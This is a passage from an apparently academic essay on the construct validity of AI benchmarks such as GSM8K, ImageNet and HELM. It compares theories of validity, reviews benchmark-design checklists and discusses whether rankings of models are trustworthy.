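Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instruments. The definition is then found only in the grading code and the annotators' instructions, where most outsiders can't examine it. A maths teacher may have strong opinions about whether a lucky answer should count, but is unlikely to learn from a grading script that it does. Writing the definition down separately lets teachers, users and policymakers debate it before anyone has spent money on the items.

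To take measurements with an instrument, the designer also needs a population, meaning the full range of cases the score is supposed to describe, and a way of sampling from it. The original framework leaves this step out because social scientists often receive their data ready-made. For the maths tutor, the population might be the questions pupils ask a tutor in an ordinary week. A model could do well on neatly written problems but badly on these questions.

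Sampling from such a population is difficult when the model is not yet in use. Pupils' questions depend on the tutor's earlier answers, so the designer can't simply replay questions that pupils asked a different system. The designer could simulate pupils, but would have to show that the simulated pupils behave like real ones.

The last step is to check the instruments and measurements for the kinds of validity that Jacobs and Wallach list. Wallach and colleagues add that most of these checks can expose faults in the definition as well as in the instruments, and the four levels help the designer tell which is at fault. Suppose two graders score the same set of solutions differently. If both follow the definition in the table, at least one is applying it badly. If one requires valid steps and the other doesn't, the designer can't tell whether the difference comes from the definitions, the grading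 or both.

They say that designers must repeat these checks whenever someone uses a benchmark in a new context, and that high-stakes uses require stronger evidence. They also admit that deciding when a measurement is "sufficiently valid" is among the trickiest parts of the process and has no definitive answer. This is a serious gap in the framework, because designers who follow it will know what to look for but not when they have enough evidence.

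### Is it worth the trouble?

Wallach et al. answer several objections from colleagues, including that current evaluations "kind of work" and everybody uses them. They reply that "kind of" is no longer good enough now that people use these systems in so many real-world settings, and that researchers widely recognise the evaluations' limitations. This reply mostly reports what other people think, and it won't persuade an engineer who finds GSM8K good enough for checking whether last week's training run helped.

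GSM-Symbolic, with its supposedly irrelevant clauses, is a better answer to the engineer's objection. The test "kind of worked", in that it produced plausible numbers, but the later repetition suggests that it led researchers to a false conclusion about what GPT-4o could do. The objection still has some force, because comparing two versions of a model does not require a theory of reasoning.

Others object that they already check their instruments against labelled data. Wallach and colleagues respond that this is a very narrow test of validity. They are right, because the labels may be wrong too. For example, a grader that agreed perfectly with GSM8K's answer key would also agree with the key's mistakes.

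Their reply to the objection that evaluating AI "isn't social science" is weaker. They say that people use generative AI for subjective, human tasks, so measuring many of its capabilities is a new kind of social science. That is plausible for demeaning language but rather strained for arithmetic. They could have answered more simply that anyone who wants to measure something unobservable faces the problem of validity, whether or not it concerns society.

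They underestimate the work involved. They say that the framework "shouldn't be a heavy lift" for people who already think about their assumptions, and that nobody is obliged to consult a social scientist. But in their own main example, about text that demeans social groups, the designer has to choose suitable annotators, write comprehensive guidelines with examples and counterexamples, train the annotators and run pilot studies. They warn that too much of this may burn the annotators out. Every designer should write a definition, since that takes little effort. Gathering evidence of validity is much more work, and it makes sense to do more of it when more depends on the score.

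Wallach and colleagues concede that getting the whole field to adopt the framework would take a lot of work. They compare the framework to the separation of a computer's logical structure from its physical construction, which IBM introduced with System/360 in the 1960s. That separation was valuable because many different machines could follow one specification. A definition of mathematical reasoning would likewise be valuable if several teams built tests to fit it. GSM1k, which its designers wrote to match GSM8K, is a small example.

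They do not promise that better measurement will lead to better AI or better regulation. They point out that, as the social sciences have shown many times, understanding a problem doesn't automatically improve policy.

### Three accounts of construct validity

A designer has to know what evidence of construct validity should show before gathering it. Psychologists and educational researchers have given three main answers, which differ over what it means for a test to measure something.

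#### Cronbach and Meehl's network

According to Cronbach and Meehl, we say what a construct is by stating the laws in which it occurs, and a connected set of such laws is a nomological network. The laws may link constructs to each other, constructs to observable things, or observable things to each other, but at least some must involve something observable. A network for mathematical reasoning might include the claims that models which reason well solve new problems about as well as published ones and do no better when a problem's numbers are familiar.

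They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with sweating after bad exam news. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that the scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the person is and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly correlate with social class or career aims. Ambition now looks like a poor explanation. If the current theory of anxiety fits all these results, psychologists can be fairly confident that the test measures anxiety.

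Sometimes the correlations also put limits on how much of a score reflects the construct. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. Suppose psychologists define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle that requires some creativity, we can tentatively say that at least 0.60², or 36%, reflects creativity. The true share is then between 36% and 84%. The upper limit depends on the definition, since someone who thinks creativity draws on knowledge would not subtract the 16%.

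People can validate a test together only if they accept much the same network. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. Subramonian and colleagues say something close to this about benchmarks. Designers who treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument therefore still need to follow their advice to state a conception of the capability clearly. A user who rejects the designer's theory has to validate the test again for their own purposes.

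AI researchers can learn more from psychology's principles of validation than from its practice, because psychologists have not been good at following this advice. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack says that few of them use nomological networks to quantify construct validity, and that the validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown as a result.

#### Messick and Kane's argument

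In the late 1980s Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, shifted attention from the construct to how people use a score. They asked whether evidence and reasonable assumptions support a particular interpretation of the score. An early form of this idea appears in Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote that one validates "only a principle for making inferences", not the test itself.

For the maths tutor, the argument might be that the model solved 95% of these problems, so it would solve about 95% of similar ones. It can therefore do grade-school mathematics, and so it can help pupils who are learning it. Each inference needs its own support. Evidence that the items are a fair sample would support the claim about similar problems, but it has no bearing on whether the model can explain them to a ten-year-old. Messick also held that the consequences of using a test are part of its validity, so harm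 to the pupils would count against the argument.

This is now the mainstream position in testing. Liu and colleagues take their definition of validity from the 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which ties validity to the interpretation of scores for proposed uses. Three American professional bodies jointly publish the *Standards*, which Bandalos (2018) describes in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences* as among the most authoritative in the field.

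#### Borsboom's cause

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury. GSM8K is a valid test of mathematical reasoning if models have such an attribute and differences in it produce differences in their scores.

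On this account, a test is either valid or not, because the attribute either has this effect or doesn't. How precisely the test measures the attribute and whether it is fair to everyone who takes it are separate questions. Jacobs and Wallach disagree that validity is all-or-nothing, as do Cronbach and Meehl, who wanted researchers to state the degree of validity as definitely as they could.

The causal account explains why a good set of correlations may not be enough. Suppose models that read well also tend to be good at maths. Scores on word problems would then correlate with scores on other maths tests, even if reading ability caused all the differences in the word-problem scores. To test this, a researcher could make the wording of the problems harder and leave the arithmetic alone, then do the reverse. Cronbach and Meehl also recommended experiments of this kind, but changing one thing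 at a time is more central to a causal account.

#### How much the choice matters

In practice the three accounts often lead to the same verdict. If a model scores 95% on GSM8K because it has memorised the answers, the score is an invalid measure of reasoning on all three. It won't agree with the model's results on new problems, as the network requires. The argument fails because it depends on a false inference from these problems to similar ones. And the score is caused by memory rather than by the reasoning the benchmark is meant to measure.

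The three accounts differ in how they treat a model that passes every test of reasoning anyone can devise, but by a process quite unlike what people mean by reasoning. On the network account, the model has the capability, because all the expected relations hold. Someone who accepts the causal account would want to know how the model produces its answers. Someone who accepts Messick and Kane's account would ask what the school intends to do with the model, and might not need to decide whether it can reason.

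### Freiesleben's case for networks

The philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2026) argues for Cronbach and Meehl's account in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. He thinks the causal account demands too much. It is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an inner attribute, rather than to behave as reasoners do. Researchers who study models' inner workings have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as the location of Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge and addition, but have not shown a robust link between internal structures and anything as broad as reasoning.

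Freiesleben complains that Messick and Kane say little about what the construct is. Their account concerns what people may infer from a score, and it covers so much, including the ethics of using the test, that it is hard to see where construct validity is established. He notes that Kane thought inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network. He also thinks AI researchers have a practical advantage over psychologists, who struggle to get the same people to take dozens of different tests, because a language model can easily take them all.

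Freiesleben illustrates the method using reasoning as an example. The researcher first sets out a network of abilities, then designs a test. Freiesleben borrows his network from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has three layers. The bottom layer contains narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence, solving a syllogism or planning several moves ahead. The middle layer contains broad capabilities, including reasoning and working memory, and the top layer is a single general ability.

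Next, the researcher builds a benchmark for each narrow task. One item might ask what comes after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, with only 21 counted as correct. The items have to represent the task fairly and must not have been in the models' training data. Two independent benchmarks for continuing sequences should produce similar scores. Anyone who wants to use the scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms should check that high scorers are better at tax forms.

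The reasoning score is a weighted average of the scores on the narrow tasks. The researcher then checks how it correlates with scores for other capabilities across many models. In Freiesleben's example, reasoning should correlate positively with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence. If both predictions hold, the benchmark measures reasoning as this network defines it.

A failed prediction is hard to interpret. Some studies suggest that language models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. One of the benchmarks may be bad, or reasoning and working memory may not be connected in language models as they are in people, in which case the benchmarks are fine and the network of predicted relationships is wrong. Freiesleben acknowledges that there is no straightforward way to decide. He recommends suspecting the benchmarks first, because researchers have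 only recently begun to validate them rigorously.

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that when a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been a poor one. The failure shows only that the link between test and theory is unreliable, and researchers can't use that link until they have stronger evidence for one or the other. Cronbach and Meehl advised them to consider how much other evidence supports each.

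Given that advice, Freiesleben's preference for blaming the benchmark is hard to justify. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory is a well-supported account of human abilities, but he admits that it may not fit language models, so the theory is in doubt as well as the benchmark. He has a good reason to start with a human theory, because people will understand "reasoning" in the human sense whatever researchers intend. That makes it desirable for models to fit the theory, but it doesn't show that they do.

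Success would also be hard to interpret. Larger and newer models tend to be better at most things, so scores for reasoning and working memory would probably correlate across models even if the two had no particular connection. Scores for reasoning and emotional intelligence might well correlate too, when the theory says they shouldn't. Fifty models also provide less evidence than fifty people, since many of the models share training data or descend from the same earlier model.

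Researchers may also try to rescue a favourite benchmark by changing the theory behind it. Cronbach and Meehl recognised that test developers are tempted to say "so much the worse for the theory." They accept that researchers may revise a theory, but they point out that doing so redefines the construct, and they require new data to test the revised theory before anyone publishes it.

A designer can use different accounts for different purposes. Freiesleben mentions the proposal that the three are complementary, and this seems the most sensible position. For a modest claim, such as a claim that a model can solve grade-school word problems, an argument in the style of Messick and Kane is enough, because most people know what such problems are. A designer who claims to measure reasoning in general needs something like a network as well, because the claim's meaning is unclear without one.

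### Designing a benchmark around its evidence

The worksheet by Liu and colleagues is part of evidence-centred benchmark design, a procedure they adapted from the work of Robert Mislevy and others. The designer first specifies which models the benchmark is for, who will read the scores and how they will use them. The rest of the design has five modules, and the designer has to describe, justify and support the choices in each.

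Many designers describe their grading rule without justifying it or supporting the justification with evidence. A designer might justify GSM8K's exact-match grading by claiming that a model rarely reaches the right number without sound reasoning. To support that claim, the designer would have people read a sample of the solutions marked correct and count how many use sound reasoning.

Liu and colleagues applied their worksheet to three benchmarks. BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions from real users. SuperGLUE combines eight existing datasets into a test of general language understanding, and HELM is a much larger collection that tests models on many tasks and in many respects. These are some of the things they found:

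| Part of the design | What the designer has to decide | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Who will use the scores, and for what | HELM's designers leave users to decide how to interpret the results |
| Capability | What to measure, and why | SuperGLUE's designers treat causal reasoning as part of general language understanding but do not define it or explain the connection |
| Content | Which items could provide evidence of the capability | HELM's designers use BoolQ to measure social bias, among other things, without explaining why it is suitable |
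| Adaptation | How to prompt or train each model for the test | HELM's designers fix the prompts and give each model five examples; the designers of BoolQ and SuperGLUE leave this open |
| Assembly | Which of the available items to use | HELM's designers use at most 1,000 items per dataset but do not describe exactly how they picked them |
| Evidence | How to score responses and combine the scores | Designers often justify a scoring rule only by calling it standard or by citing earlier work |

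The use of BoolQ to measure social bias is the most worrying of these. Its designers collected the questions to test reading comprehension, and there is no obvious reason why the answers should reveal a model's prejudices. HELM's designers also introduced a new measure of bias, which counts words associated with different groups, such as surnames common among Hispanic people, and compares the counts with an equal split. Liu and colleagues ask why an equal split is the right standard, and often it wouldn't be. For example, a model that answers questions about the history of Mexico ought to mention more Hispanic surnames than Asian ones.

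HELM describes accuracy as an umbrella term for the standard accuracy-like metrics. This defines the construct as whatever the instrument measures, so nobody could discover that the instrument measures it badly.

Some of the other findings may reflect gaps in the documentation rather than the design. Liu and colleagues read only the papers that introduced the three benchmarks, not the websites or code, which might show how HELM's designers picked their items. They also acknowledge that they may have misread some passages and that three benchmarks cannot represent the whole field. Still, showing whether HELM measures social bias requires an argument, and the natural place for that argument is the paper, not the code.

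Liu and colleagues worry that their method could discourage people from building benchmarks, because it requires extensive documentation and sometimes new experiments. They also fear that designers will treat the worksheet as a checklist. A team with little time could reasonably begin with the intended use and the choice of items, since a mistake there can make the rest of the work pointless.

### What 445 benchmark papers contain

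Bean and colleagues looked at far more benchmarks in less detail. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then screened the titles and abstracts, which left 522. On a trial sample of 50 papers, the model kept eight of the nine that a human would have kept. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then selected the 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

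Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. While 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, this could be as little as an argument that the tasks were realistic. Comparisons with other benchmarks appeared in 35.2% of the papers and comparisons with human performance in 32.4%. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

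Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Even on a simple benchmark with 1,000 test problems, a score of 95% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, if we treat the problems as a random sample. If another model scores 96%, the difference could easily be luck.

Some of these figures are much less reliable than others. Agreement on the 46 papers that two people reviewed averaged .524, but it varied greatly between questions. Bean and colleagues measure it with a statistic called kappa:

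κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where P is the proportion of papers on which the two reviewers agreed and k is the number of possible answers. For a yes-or-no question this comes to 2P − 1. When the question was whether a paper explicitly defined what it measured, the reviewers agreed only 53.7% of the time, which gives a kappa of .07. Tossing a coin would have done almost as well. Kappa was .32 for whether the definition was contested and .31 for whether the designers had assessed the validity of their own benchmark.

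The first of these results is even worse than it looks, because two reviewers who answered at random but said "yes" 78.2% of the time would have agreed on about 66% of the papers. The sample is small, so some of the shortfall may be due to chance, but the reviewers evidently disagreed about what counts as an explicit definition. The figures of 78.2%, 47.8% and 53.4% are therefore only rough impressions. Bean and colleagues give no figure for agreement about the use of statistics, but the 16.0% is probably more trustworthy, because it is easy to see whether a table has error bars.

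Reviewers judged a paper's claims consistent with the scope of its definition in 435 cases and inconsistent in only 18, and they agreed on this question 92.7% of the time. Designers apparently don't often claim more than their own definitions allow. If so, the weak points are more likely to be the definitions themselves and the connection between a definition and the benchmark's items.

The review may not represent the benchmarks that matter most, because it leaves out those published in specialist journals and those that companies release without formal peer review.

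### The eight recommendations

Bean and colleagues turn their findings into a checklist under eight headings and try it out on GSM8K:

| Recommendation | What the designer should do | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Give a precise definition, say what it excludes and measure any components separately | Clear definition, but one score for both reading and reasoning |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Control for unrelated skills and check that automatic graders work | Needs arithmetic, but has no built-in calculator |
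| Construct a representative dataset | Sample items from the whole range of the task, check them and vary the wording | Varied problems that people checked, but no reworded versions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Say where the items came from and compare results with the original | Does not apply, because the problems were new |
| Prepare for contamination | Test whether models have seen the items and keep some private | No private items |
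| Use statistics to compare models | Report the sample size and the uncertainty in the scores | Several runs, with standard deviations |
| Analyse the errors | Find out what kinds of mistakes models make and whether unrelated skills explain them | No error analysis |
| Justify construct validity | Explain how the items and scoring rule follow from the definition | Comparison with earlier datasets, but no account of how maths problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

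Some of this advice is easy to follow. For example, a benchmark that requires a strict answer format can let models retry after a formatting mistake, so that formatting does not affect the score. Other advice takes more thought. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that borrows AIME questions will not measure how well models handle awkward numbers, even though each question is sound.

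Bean and colleagues do not expect every benchmark to meet every recommendation. They suggest that designers publish the completed checklist as an appendix and explain whatever they skipped. They have not tested whether using the checklist leads to better benchmarks, and the low agreement between their reviewers suggests that two people could fill it in quite differently for the same benchmark.

Of the recommendations, analysing errors probably offers the most for the least effort. Cronbach and Meehl called watching how people work through a test one of the best informal ways to find out what it measures. If pupils keep losing marks on a maths test because they misread the questions, a low score does not mean that they are bad at maths. A designer can discover the same problem in a benchmark by reading fifty of a model's wrong answers, which takes an afternoon and does not require a theory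 of reasoning.

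## The view that a benchmark need only rank models

Few of the benchmarks behind the main advances in machine learning would pass the checks that Wallach and colleagues recommend. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt (2025) writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that researchers have generally split a dataset into a training set and a test set, let everyone use the training set however they like, and ranked the resulting models on the test set. They can do this without first defining a capability.

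### The case for the view

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts the usual criticisms of benchmarks, including that they narrow research, reward gaming and reproduce social biases. But he points out that benchmarks have worked. ImageNet, a collection of photographs that models must sort into 1,000 classes, supported steady improvements in image recognition for nearly a decade. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images sorted into only ten classes.

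Statisticians recommend locking a test set away, because people who repeatedly see their results on it may adjust their models to its chance features. Machine learning researchers have used benchmarks successfully even though they put their test sets on the internet. Hardt's explanation is that models keep their order on new data even when their scores change. He therefore calls rankings, rather than scores, the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

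The first sponsors of benchmarks also needed rankings. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) traces the method to DARPA, the American defence research agency, which had paid for much over-optimistic AI research. In 1966, for instance, Minsky and Papert asked students to build a large part of a visual system in one summer. DARPA later struggled to tell whether anyone had made progress on such problems. In the late 1980s it began setting concrete problems with public training data and hidden test data, so that an official could see which system did better without having a theory of vision.

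*ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) gives a reason to trust rankings more than scores. If two copies of a benchmark have different proportions of random labels, a model's scores on them will differ, even though both copies measure the same thing. For example, replacing 40% of the labels in a 1,000-class test with random ones would lower one model's score from 85% to about 51% and another's from 80% to about 48%, but the first model would still rank higher.

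Hardt's group has since proved that a benchmark with noisy labels can still rank models correctly, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. If annotators are unreliable, the best policy for ranking is to collect only one label per item. GSM8K's designers paid several people to check each answer, but a designer who accepts this result would not.

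The argument holds only if the errors affect all models alike, and sometimes they don't. The GSM8K grader that rejected "$7.00", for example, penalised models that write prices that way. Random mistakes in the answer key are fairly harmless to a ranking, but a grader that rejects correct answers because of one model's style can put the models in the wrong order.

### The evidence from image recognition

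*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested whether years of competition had fitted models to the particular pictures in the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. The researchers built a new test set for each, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs from Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and had crowdworkers check them under the original instructions. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 pictures from the original source, and two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done for the original.

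Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The loss on ImageNet was equivalent to about five years of progress. But the models' ranking hardly changed. AlexNet, the 2012 model that began the deep learning boom, came 64th on both versions of ImageNet. The original leader dropped to third and the fourth-placed model rose to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new test.

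A straight line describes the relation between the old and new ImageNet scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model with 60% on the old test would get about 46% on the new one, a loss of 14 points, and a model with 80% would get about 69%, a loss of 11. If researchers had fitted their models to the old test set, we would expect the better models to lose more, since they came later and had the most opportunity for that. Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were slightly harder. They could recover almost the original scores by using only the easiest of their candidate pictures.

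While these new test sets were meant to be as similar as possible to the old ones, Salaudeen and Hardt tried to make their dataset, ImageNot, as different as possible from ImageNet. Like ImageNet, it has 1,000 classes and 1,000 training pictures per class, but its classes are arbitrary nouns that do not appear in ImageNet, which has 147 categories of dog. A program chose the pictures from a huge web crawl by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions of the classes, with no human labelling.

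They then took six architectures (designs for neural networks) from the ImageNet era, trained each from scratch on ImageNot and tested it there. The best model scored only about 50%, against about 85% on ImageNet, but the architectures ranked in the same order on both datasets. Each also improved on AlexNet by about as much as it had on ImageNet. The researchers already knew which order they hoped to see, so they decided in advance to adjust only a few training settings, and gave every architecture the same number of attempts.

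Six architectures would come out in the same order by chance only once in 720 times, so luck is a poor explanation. However, Salaudeen and Hardt chose architectures that marked major advances over a decade. Their result suggests that researchers using ImageNot would have recognised the same breakthroughs. It is weaker evidence about whether a benchmark can separate this month's two best models, which is what most readers of a leaderboard want to know.

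There is some evidence that flawed labels can make a benchmark's ranking of models unreliable. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) rescored models against improved labels. The old and new scores rose together closely among the weaker half of the models, but less closely among the strongest. For the strongest models, a gain on the original labels was no longer a reliable sign of better image recognition.

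ImageNet rankings also transfer less well to other datasets for a newer kind of model, which learns from images and text together. *LOVM* (2023) shows that the order of these models changes from one dataset to another in ways that a ranking by ImageNet accuracy doesn't capture.

### Why language models are harder to rank

Salaudeen and Hardt could give every architecture the same training data, but companies train language models on different and often secret collections of text. A model may therefore rank higher because it has seen more material that resembles the test. In the cases of memorisation on GSM8K, models had seen actual test items, but practice on thousands of similar word problems would be enough to raise a model's rank. Hardt compares this to an exam in which a weaker student beats a stronger one by cramming.

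Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured how much this matters. They tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, including GSM8K, and compared the rankings with a statistic called Kendall's τ. To calculate it, one looks at every pair of models and asks whether two benchmarks put them in the same order. Ignoring ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

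Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated rankings give about 0. The average across benchmarks was 0.52, so two benchmarks disagreed about which model was better in roughly one pair of models in four. Benchmarks for the same skill did not agree much more closely. The average for the maths category, which contains only GSM8K and MathQA, was 0.55.

The researchers then gave all the models the same extra training on each benchmark's own training set before testing them on it. The average τ rose to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks still ranked about one pair of models in eight in opposite orders. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the maths category, the average τ rose to 0.84.

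This is good evidence that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement, but the models tested had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. They also ranged down to 70 million, and such large differences in size make it easier for benchmarks to agree. The remedy is sometimes impractical, because many benchmarks no longer come with training data and some companies don't make it easy for outsiders to train their models further.

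The extra training also changes what the ranking measures. Zhang and colleagues say the ranking compares the models' potential, and they recommend it for choosing a model to adapt. A school that wants to use a maths tutor without further training should still test the models without it, as Zhang and colleagues accept.

Hardt raises another difficulty, which extra training doesn't solve. As models overtake the people who grade them, researchers would like to use other models as graders, but these tend to favour their own answers. Statistical methods can correct for this bias using a few human labels, but when the model under test is at least as good as the grader, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

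### Combining several tasks

ImageNet had one task, whereas people use a language model for many. A designer who wants a single ranking has to combine the results, and the choice of method can decide the winner. Suppose three models have these scores:

| Model | Maths | Reading | Coding | Equal weights | Maths counts half | Reading counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 60 | 64 | 72 | **77** | 69 |
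| B | 69 | 89 | 61 | 73 | 72 | **77** |
| C | 75 | 75 | 75 | **75** | 75 | 75 |

C wins if all the tasks count equally, A wins if maths counts for half, and B wins if reading counts for half. In the last two columns, the other two tasks count for a quarter each. The designer has to choose between these orders by deciding how much each task matters. Further testing would not show which order is right, because the scores are not in dispute.

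The designer could instead ignore the sizes of the scores and add up each model's places. C comes second, second and first, for a total of 5. A has 6 and B has 7, so C wins again with the lowest total. If the designer then adds two weak models that score about 80 in maths and 40 in everything else, C falls to fourth in maths and its total rises to 7. A stays at 6 and takes the lead, although the scores of A and C haven't changed.

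Hardt reports that adding weak models to real benchmarks can change the order of the top models. He compares the tasks to voters and the models to candidates. Voting theorists have long known that no way of combining rankings is perfect. For benchmarks, the trade-off is that more diverse tasks make the combined ranking more sensitive to irrelevant changes.

Averaging the scores avoids this problem but creates others. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) warns that one poor result may give a low rank to a model that is good at the other tasks. Companies can also influence the ranking by leaving tasks out. If A's developer publishes only the results for maths and coding, A leads with an average of 78. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) observes that developers now mostly announce results in press releases and blog posts, where they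 highlight selected benchmarks.

### From a ranking to a wider claim

Freiesleben and Zezulka try to say exactly what a benchmark result can support. They follow Messick and Kane's approach to validity and write the general form of an inference as

M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A stands for additional assumptions, and I is the conclusion. The result supports the conclusion only together with the assumptions, so whoever draws the conclusion has to find evidence for them. They describe five kinds of inference, which apply to GSM8K roughly as follows if one model ranks above another:

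| Inference | Conclusion | What one must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The first model would also do better on fresh problems from the same source | The models are independent of the test items, and the items are a large enough random sample |
| Extrapolation | It would do better on other tests of school maths | The order holds for related problems and under other scoring rules |
| Conceptualisation | It is better at school maths | The problems capture the task and its full range, and the scoring rule reflects success |
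| Predictability | No model could do much better than the best one so far | Researchers have tried sufficiently varied models with enough data, and the data include the relevant information |
| Decision | The school should use it as a tutor | The rule for choosing reflects what the school values, is fair to different groups of pupils and has no harmful side effects |

If the evidence for an assumption is poor, one should draw a narrower conclusion, as Freiesleben and Zezulka do for ImageNet. The new test sets showed that ImageNet scores are weak evidence of how often models would make mistakes on other pictures. Its rankings transfer much better, so Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude, as Salaudeen and Hardt do, that ImageNet is good enough for tracking engineering progress in computer vision.

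They are less satisfied with how ImageNet defined success. The official competition let a model make five guesses per picture and gave full credit if one of them was right. A model could call a miniature schnauzer a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan and still get full credit if its fifth guess was "miniature schnauzer". A model that guessed two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign would get no credit, even if the dog was sitting in a street.

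In their other example, the scores matter more than the order. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to predict how 15-year-olds were doing, using surveys of more than 4,200 American families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best model scored 0.19 for school grades. When researchers simulated new test samples, a different model won more than half the time.

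The ranking was therefore almost useless for school grades. But all the models did badly, which interested sociologists because they wanted to know whether anyone can predict such outcomes. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that predictions from the data usually available will probably be poor, but they don't conclude that nobody can predict these outcomes. The survey had 12,942 variables, about three for every family, and still left out some things that mattered. For example, one girl got better grades than the models predicted because she had strong support from people outside her immediate family.

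### Does a ranking need a conception of the task?

Subramonian and colleagues could object that nobody can rank models without deciding what counts as doing better. For example, whether invalid steps count against a solution can change which of two models comes first. Wallach and colleagues could add that "better at reasoning" is as much a claim about a construct as "good at reasoning". Both objections are correct. The example of the three models supports them, because choosing a set of weights means taking a view about what general ability consists of.

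Hardt's best answer is that models may rank in much the same order whichever conception the designer chooses. ImageNot's arbitrary classes gave the same order as ImageNet's carefully chosen ones. When Zhang and colleagues gave all the models equal extra training, benchmarks for different skills often agreed nearly as well as benchmarks for the same skill. A single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70% without the extra training.

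They also ranked models without using a task, by measuring how well each one predicted ordinary text from 2025, which none could have seen before. These models had not been trained to follow instructions. The resulting order agreed with the models' benchmark rankings after extra training, with an average τ of 0.78. A developer choosing one of these models to build on can reasonably do so without defining reasoning.

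The answer is less helpful to anyone who wants to know about reasoning in particular. The underlying factor rises with the amount of computation used to train a model, so the rankings may largely reflect which models were trained with more computation. If every benchmark gives the same order, a high place on a reasoning benchmark is no more informative about reasoning than a high place on a reading benchmark. And a school can't tell from the order alone whether even the best model is good enough to teach its pupils.

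The 24 benchmarks also define success in similar ways. Most are multiple-choice tests, and nearly all score only the final answer. Their agreement therefore can't show that ranking models by sound reasoning would give the same order. Researchers could test this by collecting several dozen models' solutions to GSM8K, ranking the models once by final answers and once by whether every step is valid, and calculating τ between the two rankings. If τ were close to 1, people who only want to rank models could stop arguing about which definition of success to use.

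## Which capabilities a task involves

A designer who says that a task requires reading and arithmetic is claiming that a model with both capabilities will do well and that a model lacking either will do badly. Testing that claim requires some idea of what it means for a model to have a capability.

### What it means to have a capability

Defining a capability as something a model does reliably when tested is too strict in one way and too lenient in another.

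Treating every failure as a lack of the capability is too strict, because a model may fail for reasons that have little to do with the capability. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what a person is able to do, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. A pupil who knows long division may still get it wrong in a noisy room. Similarly, many language models solve more problems if the prompt includes worked examples or asks for step-by-step reasoning, even though the models themselves haven't changed.

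Correct answers alone are too lenient a test of a capability, because a model may succeed by accident. Suppose a prompt tells a model to answer "72" to every question, then gives it a word problem about Natalia's hair clips whose answer is 72. The model answers correctly without doing any arithmetic. A model that has memorised the answer can also get it right without doing the arithmetic.

The conditional analysis of model abilities adapts a long-debated idea in philosophy, that a person can do something if they would succeed if they tried. On this analysis, a model has a capability if there are some conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". A model counts as trying to solve a problem if that is the best explanation of its output, which does not imply that it has intentions. A researcher can check this by changing the problem. Suppose Natalia sells clips to 48 friends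 in April and half as many in May, and the model correctly answers that she sold 72 in total. If the model is trying to solve the problem, its answer should change to 75 when there are 50 friends in April, and stay at 72 when only Natalia's name is changed. A model that was following an instruction to say "72" would still say it when there are 50 friends.

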